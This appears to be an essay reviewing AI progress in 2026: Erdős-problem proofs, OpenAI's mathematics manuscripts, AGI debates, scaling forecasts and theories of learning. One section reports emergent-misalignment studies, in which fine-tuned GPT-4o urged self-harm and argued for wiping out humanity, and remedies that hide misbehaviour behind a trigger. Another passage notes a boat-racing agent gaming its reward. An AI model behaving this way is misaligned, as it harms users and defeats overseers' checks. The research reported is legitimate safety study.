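Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is good for judging novelty because the proof is short. Suppose some of the 12 guests at a party are friends with each other. A tree is a pattern of friendships that connects everyone in it without forming a loop, such as a chain of five people or one person with four friends. If the guests form three separate groups of four, and everyone is friends with everyone else in their group, there are 18 friendships but no five-person tree. The conjecture implies that with 19 friendships, every five-person tree must appear. In general, it says that n guests with more than n(k − 2)/2 friendships must include every tree of k people.

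Adamczewski and Bloom summarise Astra's proof in *FrontierMath Erdős*. For every possible order of the 12 guests, the proof counts the friends of whoever is first, then adds up these counts. Each guest comes first in 11! orders (11 × 10 × … × 1), so with m friendships the total is 2m × 11!. The proof shows that if some five-person tree is missing, the total can't exceed 3 × 12!. Dividing both by 11! gives 2m ≤ 36, so there are at most 18 friendships in that case.

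The limit of 3 × 12! comes from building up the tree in steps. For a chain, each step uses a simple swap. In some lines, a friend of the first guest stands further back, and the people ahead of that friend include a chain of four that starts with the first guest. If the first guest and that friend swap places, the friend then starts a chain of five among the same people. In each line, the swap fails for at most one of the friends who would have completed the shorter chain. Each person added to the chain therefore raises the limit by at most 12!, and going from two people to five raises it from zero to 3 × 12!.

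Counting one thing in two ways and averaging over all orders are standard tools in combinatorics, and they must have appeared many times in Astra's training text. But mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for six decades and proved only special cases. On the ladder of generalisation, the proof is a new combination of familiar skills, and a hard one to find. It is much less like Einstein's theory of gravity, which needed ideas that no physicist had yet put into words. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everybody had missed, so experts will need time to decide how original the five proofs are. They consider the proof of problem 571 the most difficult and have not yet worked out how it relates to earlier research.

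Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture in problem 1, which dates from about 1931. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Two examples are {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes if n is large enough. A system that merely averaged what mathematicians had written would probably not have tried to refute a conjecture of Erdős that had stood for so long.

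The proofs of problem 126 are further evidence that Astra was not reciting a stored argument. The problem concerns a set of n positive whole numbers and asks how many primes divide the sum of some two of them. In {1, 3, 5}, for example, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, so the primes are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős wanted a stronger bound. In four attempts, Astra produced what seem to be three different proofs, the best of which showed that the number grows at least as fast as √n.

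*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, including the five that Astra solved. The several hundred proofs that OpenAI released earlier that month included solutions to many of them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them by the company's own judgment. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

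The release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. If specialists confirm even a few results of this importance, the release will be stronger evidence than Epoch's test that a model can go beyond its training text. But the checking was still far from complete two months after the release.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came within 24 hours. One manuscript contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and two others depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements and citations.

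By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has at least one main result, that is more than 150 proofs. That would be remarkable even if every other manuscript were wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

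Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches the original problem and decide whether it matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has done much to promote Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his part of number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one of the seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The proofs can also be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

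### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies under the title *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

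Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. Still, the result suggests that an agent can write the code and run the experiments without being able to tell which experiments would answer the question, a kind of judgement that is hard to reward with a program.

### Whether this amounts to general intelligence

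In February 2026, before any of Astra's results, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence, meaning enough breadth and depth of ability by the standard we apply to people. They thought it unfair to require a machine to be perfect or to know every subject, since we don't require this of a person. They also rejected the demand for revolutionary discoveries, a standard that, like the Einstein test, almost no human would meet.

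Their case is less convincing on learning. A person of ordinary intelligence can start a new job and be much better at it after six months. A system that can't learn this way could solve Erdős problems and still lack part of what AGI requires.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. In their view, a system can produce the answers a person would give without having the abilities the person used to reach them. This is a reasonable worry about exam questions, since the training text contains so many similar answers, but it has less force against a proof that nobody had written. Astra can't have approximated the human answer to problem 548, because there was none. The critics could still say that mathematics and puzzle games are only two fields, and that a general intelligence would have to do comparably well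 in many others.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has objected to how researchers measure such abilities. In a 2025 study, she and her colleagues gave models and people puzzles similar to Chollet's and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were in text form, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules more often relied on superficial features rather than the idea the puzzle was meant to test. Someone who checked only the answers would have overestimated how well the models understood the puzzles.

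Her objection applies less strongly to *ARC-AGI-3*, because a player with the wrong rule usually gets stuck when a later level uses the rule differently. Astra's notes also partly show what it had worked out. In one game it kept track of the lengths of coloured bars, which button changed each one, and the order in which to press the buttons. But ARC Prize selected those examples, and nobody has systematically compared the model's rules with the ones the designers intended.

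Hector Zenil and colleagues proposed a stricter test, SuperARC, in 2025. A model must continue a sequence or write a program that generates it, and shorter programs score higher, based on the idea of Kolmogorov complexity. Zenil's team found that newer language models were not reliably better than older ones and attributed the models' successes to memorisation. The team's own method did best on short binary sequences.

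Anyone can generate new sequences for SuperARC, so contamination is easy to avoid. But the winning method was built on the same theory as the test, and it can't hold a conversation or play an unfamiliar game. Because such a specialised method came first, the test probably measures something narrower than general intelligence. The results also predate the systems of late 2026.

### How much credit imitation deserves

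OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to determine exactly how much each factor contributed to its success. But the results rule out some simple explanations, such as that Astra succeeded only because it had so many attempts. In Epoch's test, all five models had one attempt at each problem, with the same tools and nominally the same budget, and only Astra solved any. Astra spent more than Epoch intended because its prices were not yet public, so Epoch excluded a solution that had cost more than $300.

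Extra attempts helped once the model was good enough. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, and Epoch spent over $220,000 to reach all five solutions. Astra also failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other problems, about three for each. If it had a 10% chance of solving one of them on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 73% of the time, so it may be able to solve some of these problems with more attempts. Even a single attempt involves much trial and error, because the model can work for many hours and test its steps in Lean.

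Tools seem to have mattered more in the games than in the proofs. The adapter raised Astra's best score by 37 percentage points. For the Erdős problems, Epoch gave the model 476,000 mathematics papers and software that let it delegate work to copies of itself. Adamczewski and Bloom say that in an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither addition improved accuracy over a simple agent with only basic tools.

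Astra probably acquired most of its knowledge through imitation. Its proofs use concepts and methods that people invented, and its shorthand in the games resembles algebra and computer code, although the games contain neither. But pretraining alone was apparently not enough. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the latest base models in March 2026 did poorly on Chollet's original 2019 puzzles when they could not reason at length before answering. Progress on those puzzles came with models that can reason at length, which companies train largely by reinforcement learning.

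The Foundation concluded in March that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers it well and its answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. The AI research in Kirgis's study meets only the first, and the agents failed there. Astra later succeeded at the Foundation's own games, where a win is easy to recognise but the rules of each game were new. Training coverage may therefore matter less than the Foundation thought.

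The exact division of credit matters little for the understanding argument, because training, tools and repeated attempts all work without a theory of general intelligence. A critic can still say that people chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures the ability to solve problems and not to find them, which is the harder part in much of mathematics. AI may be starting to find problems too. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generated some of the questions in the October manuscripts itself, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

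## What working without a theory costs

The Erdős proofs suggest that a company can make a lot of progress without a theory of general intelligence. But Joel Mokyr warned that techniques with a narrow "epistemic base" are hard to improve and adapt, and that could be true of AI even if the companies eventually succeed. The companies already have trouble predicting what a larger model will be able to do and controlling what a model learns from its examples.

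### Predicting abilities

A developer can use a formula such as Chinchilla's to forecast a model's loss, but that forecast doesn't show whether the model can do a customer's accounts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extending the trend from smaller models.

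In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergence was a "mirage" produced by how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who scores only whole answers will think the ability appeared suddenly, even though scoring each digit would show steady progress.

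This explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, finds that finer scoring smooths out some jumps but not others. Even where Schaeffer is right, the customer still needs all ten digits to be correct, and steady progress on single digits helps a forecaster only if she thought to measure it.

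Researchers have since tried to forecast test scores directly, with mixed success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that scores in existing data closely followed a simple trend only 39% of the time, and that small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula works well if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as their pretraining data are the same. So forecasts seem to work best when developers change little except the size of the model, but in practice they change much more.

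Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, allowed for such changes by studying thousands of models from many developers. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. On four of six tests, the estimate from one period still held for models released in the next. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the estimate.

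A forecast is hardest when all the small models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. In one such case, a standard curve fitted to two small models predicted a score of nearly 100% for a larger one that actually got 12%. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by helping the small models, for example by showing them part of a worked solution. In simplified form, their formula is

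score = σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)

C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the formula adds the terms for C and H, help can substitute for computation. If b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 4, showing a model half the solution (H = 0.5) raises the sum by 2, as much as multiplying the training computation by 100 would. After fitting the formula to small models given varying amounts of help, one sets H to zero and C to the planned model's value.

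On a set of school mathematics problems, this method predicted the score of a model that used a thousand times as much computation as the largest model in the fit. The model scored 25.9%. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. This result came from a version in which a stronger model, given the solution, influences the choice of each token. When it used only partial solutions, the method reduced the median error across several model families and tests from 21 points to 4.3.

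*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast other networks' scores without a formula. Its average error was about 2 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. Prediction is therefore improving without a theory of intelligence. But all these methods forecast scores on existing tests, so developers can't use them to predict an ability they haven't thought to test for.

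### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers choose a model's training examples, but they don't directly choose what it learns from them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

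*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, the model had generalised from its new Python examples to topics as distant as the future of humanity, in a way nobody had asked for.

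*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the same effect after training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. A reward is a single number, which carries too little information to specify a villain in any detail, so Wang's team suspected that the model already represented one.

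They looked for it by splitting the model's internal activity into about two million features and checking which had become more active. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had a particularly strong effect. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found many stories about villains and domination. This makes it plausible that the model learned the character from fiction, though removing those stories and retraining the model would be a firmer test.

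On this account, training a model to write bad code without explanation makes it more likely to continue as the sort of character who would do that. Nadaf contrasts this with a simpler possibility, that the parameter changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. Before any harmful training, he identified a pattern of activity in a model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking the pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This favours the first account, but blocking the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. When Nadaf trained the model on Betley's code, the security-course version produced slightly more misaligned answers than the other, the reverse of the original result.

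Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the starting model matters. They could use its internal activity on a question before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. But *Position* (2026), a critique of such research, reports misalignment rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after training on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. Some studies have found similar rates with insecure code, so a low rate may have little to do with malice in the examples.

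Domingues and colleagues conclude that the cause is still contested, partly because each explanation is based on different models, data and tests. They also found that two models could misbehave at the same overall rate but in quite different ways.

Wang's team needed only about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Domingues and colleagues report that some remedies leave a model passing the standard tests while still misbehaving when a prompt contains the right trigger. A developer who doesn't know how the behaviour arises can't easily tell whether it has gone or is only hidden.

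### How much data a person needs

Children learn to talk from far less language than Inkling was trained on. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Inkling's 45 trillion training tokens would be about 34 trillion words of English, or 340,000 times as many.

Driving provides a similar comparison. Transformer's July 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that Florida requires a learner to practise for 50 hours, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation.

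In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever said that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people and called this a very fundamental problem. He compared the models to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours. A friend who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career, because whatever made her learn so quickly will help with other things too.

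Children learn to talk from far less language than a large model needs, and sight can't explain most of that difference, because blind children learn to talk too. Sighted children do take in a lot of data through their eyes. Yann LeCun has estimated the total at about 10¹⁴ bytes by age four, roughly as much as a large model's training text.

A better reply is that evolution has already done part of a child's learning. Azerbayev (2022) presents the argument as a dialogue between two imaginary advisers. Gottfried says a child needs only one photograph to learn what a giraffe is. Edmund answers that a neural network starts from random numbers, whereas a child starts with DNA that evolution has shaped over millions of years.

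Edmund is right that the comparison is unfair, but DNA can explain only a limited amount. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which would fit into less than 800 megabytes at 2 bits each. Inkling's 975 billion parameters take up about 2 terabytes if each needs two bytes, some 2,500 times as much. So a child can't inherit nearly as much detail as a large model stores, but she could inherit a very good way of learning, with some useful biases about faces, objects and speech.

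Sutskever accepted that evolution may explain why people see and move so well. But people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He took this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm. If so, the reply about evolution doesn't really contradict him, since evolution would have produced that algorithm.

Azerbayev's advisers disagree about whether people could work that algorithm out. Gottfried puts the probability at 95% and thinks AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough. Edmund puts it at 1%, because there was no evolutionary pressure to make the algorithm understandable, and would rather train large networks. Neither gives much evidence for his number. Sutskever suggested that people have a good sense of how they are doing long before they find out whether they succeeded, as a learner driver does. When the interviewer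 asked how to give a machine the same ability, he said he had opinions but couldn't discuss them freely.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, is more cautious in Transformer's article, suggesting that people may be better only at learning what matters in human life, not at learning in general. For example, nobody is born with a useful intuition for how proteins fold.

AI companies can make up for inefficient learning by using more examples when these are easy to get, as in programming. A better learning algorithm would matter most where each example is slow or expensive to get, as in drug trials, but researchers might also find such an algorithm by trial and error, without a theory.

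### Choosing a direction

Researchers who think larger language models won't be enough disagree about what to build instead. LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, thinks the missing part is a model of how the world works that a machine can use for planning. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars. Its systems are meant to predict a summary of what will happen next. If a glass falls off a table, for example, such a system should predict broken glass and a wet floor but not the position of every drop. A robot using an earlier Meta system of this kind learned to move objects it had not seen before.

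This bet could fail for lack of data, since video of people doing everyday tasks is much harder to collect than text. So far, planning with such models works only for short, specific tasks. The bet could also be unnecessary, if language models develop good enough models of the world by themselves. The evidence is mixed. Researchers trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map they recovered from the models contained impossible streets.

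Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, which raised a billion dollars in 2026, also works on world models, including ones that generate scenes a user can move through. The company has pointed out that when a system generates only what a viewer would see, a city may look flawless from above but stop being coherent when someone tries to drive through it. If more video doesn't correct such errors, learning to generate convincing pictures may be a poor way to learn physics.

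David Silver left DeepMind and raised over a billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience, as AlphaGo Zero did. Such a system may learn to collect rewards without doing what its designers wanted. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, the program learned to circle and pick up points instead of finishing the race, because circling scored more. A system trained first on human writing at least starts with some information about what people mean by winning.

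Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, doubts that any network with fixed parameters can invent a truly new concept. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with an explicit network of concepts that can change as the system works. It reports that its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. But Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's journalists gave it the same problem, and scientists had been publishing papers about such structures for decades. People might also have to decide what form the concepts in Cao's system should take, which is an old difficulty with systems built from explicit concepts.

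These bets partly contradict each other. Silver wants to do without human data, while world models need a great deal of new data. Cao wants to build in more structure, which Richard Sutton warns against in his "bitter lesson". A good theory of intelligence might show which bets are right, but for now investors have to fund all of them and wait. Demis Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. Larger language models might reach AGI before any of the alternatives is ready, or become good enough at research to find the missing ideas themselves. Marblestone doubts this will happen soon.

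An incomplete theory can also mislead researchers. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn certain basic patterns. Their mathematics was correct, but networks with more layers can learn those patterns. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the long neglect of neural networks that LeCun recalled in his reply to Rahimi.

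### A theory of deep learning

Some researchers are trying to develop a theory of how neural networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe what they call learning mechanics, by analogy with the mechanics of physics. They admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice, but list several successful predictions.

Gradient descent can move away from a minimum if its steps are too large. Suppose the loss is ½λx², where x is the only parameter and λ measures how sharply the loss curves. A step of size η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it. With λ = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x moves further away. The boundary between these cases is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

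In real networks, when every step uses all the training data, the sharpest curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. Theorists can explain why it stops rising. Once the steps begin to overshoot, they push the network towards a region where the loss curves less sharply. Theorists can't yet explain why the curvature rises to that point in realistic networks.

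Another result already saves companies money. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again with every larger model. Theorists worked out how to adjust a network's settings with its width so that the best step size stays almost the same. A developer can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one. But the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths.

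Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws for realistic models. These exponents, such as b in the Chinchilla formula, determine how quickly loss falls. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim the first success for the exponent that describes the effect of more data. They calculate it from two properties of the text: how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. Their predictions closely matched the results for models similar to GPT-2 and LLaMA on two collections of text. If this also holds for much larger models and more varied text, researchers will be able to calculate the exponent instead of having to measure it.

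Even then, learning mechanics would be a theory of how fast the loss falls. Simon and colleagues compare three levels of studying a model to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics corresponds to physics, the level they place furthest from the model's abilities and goals. Much of it would apply equally to a network that sorts photographs of dogs and cats.

Many researchers believe that neural networks tend to learn simple functions among those that fit their data. This may be a link to general intelligence, because AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, also gives more weight to simpler explanations. If theorists could say exactly what kind of simplicity training favors, they might explain why training on text produces such general abilities, and perhaps also why training on insecure code affects a model's other answers. So far they have identified the kind of simplicity only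 in very specific cases.

They would also need a theory of the data, as Simon and colleagues agree. A network can learn only the patterns in its data, and much of a language model's generality may come from the structure of human writing. An engineer with a complete learning mechanics could calculate how quickly a network would learn a given pattern. To predict whether the network could run a hospital, she would also have to know which patterns that work depends on and whether the training text contains them.
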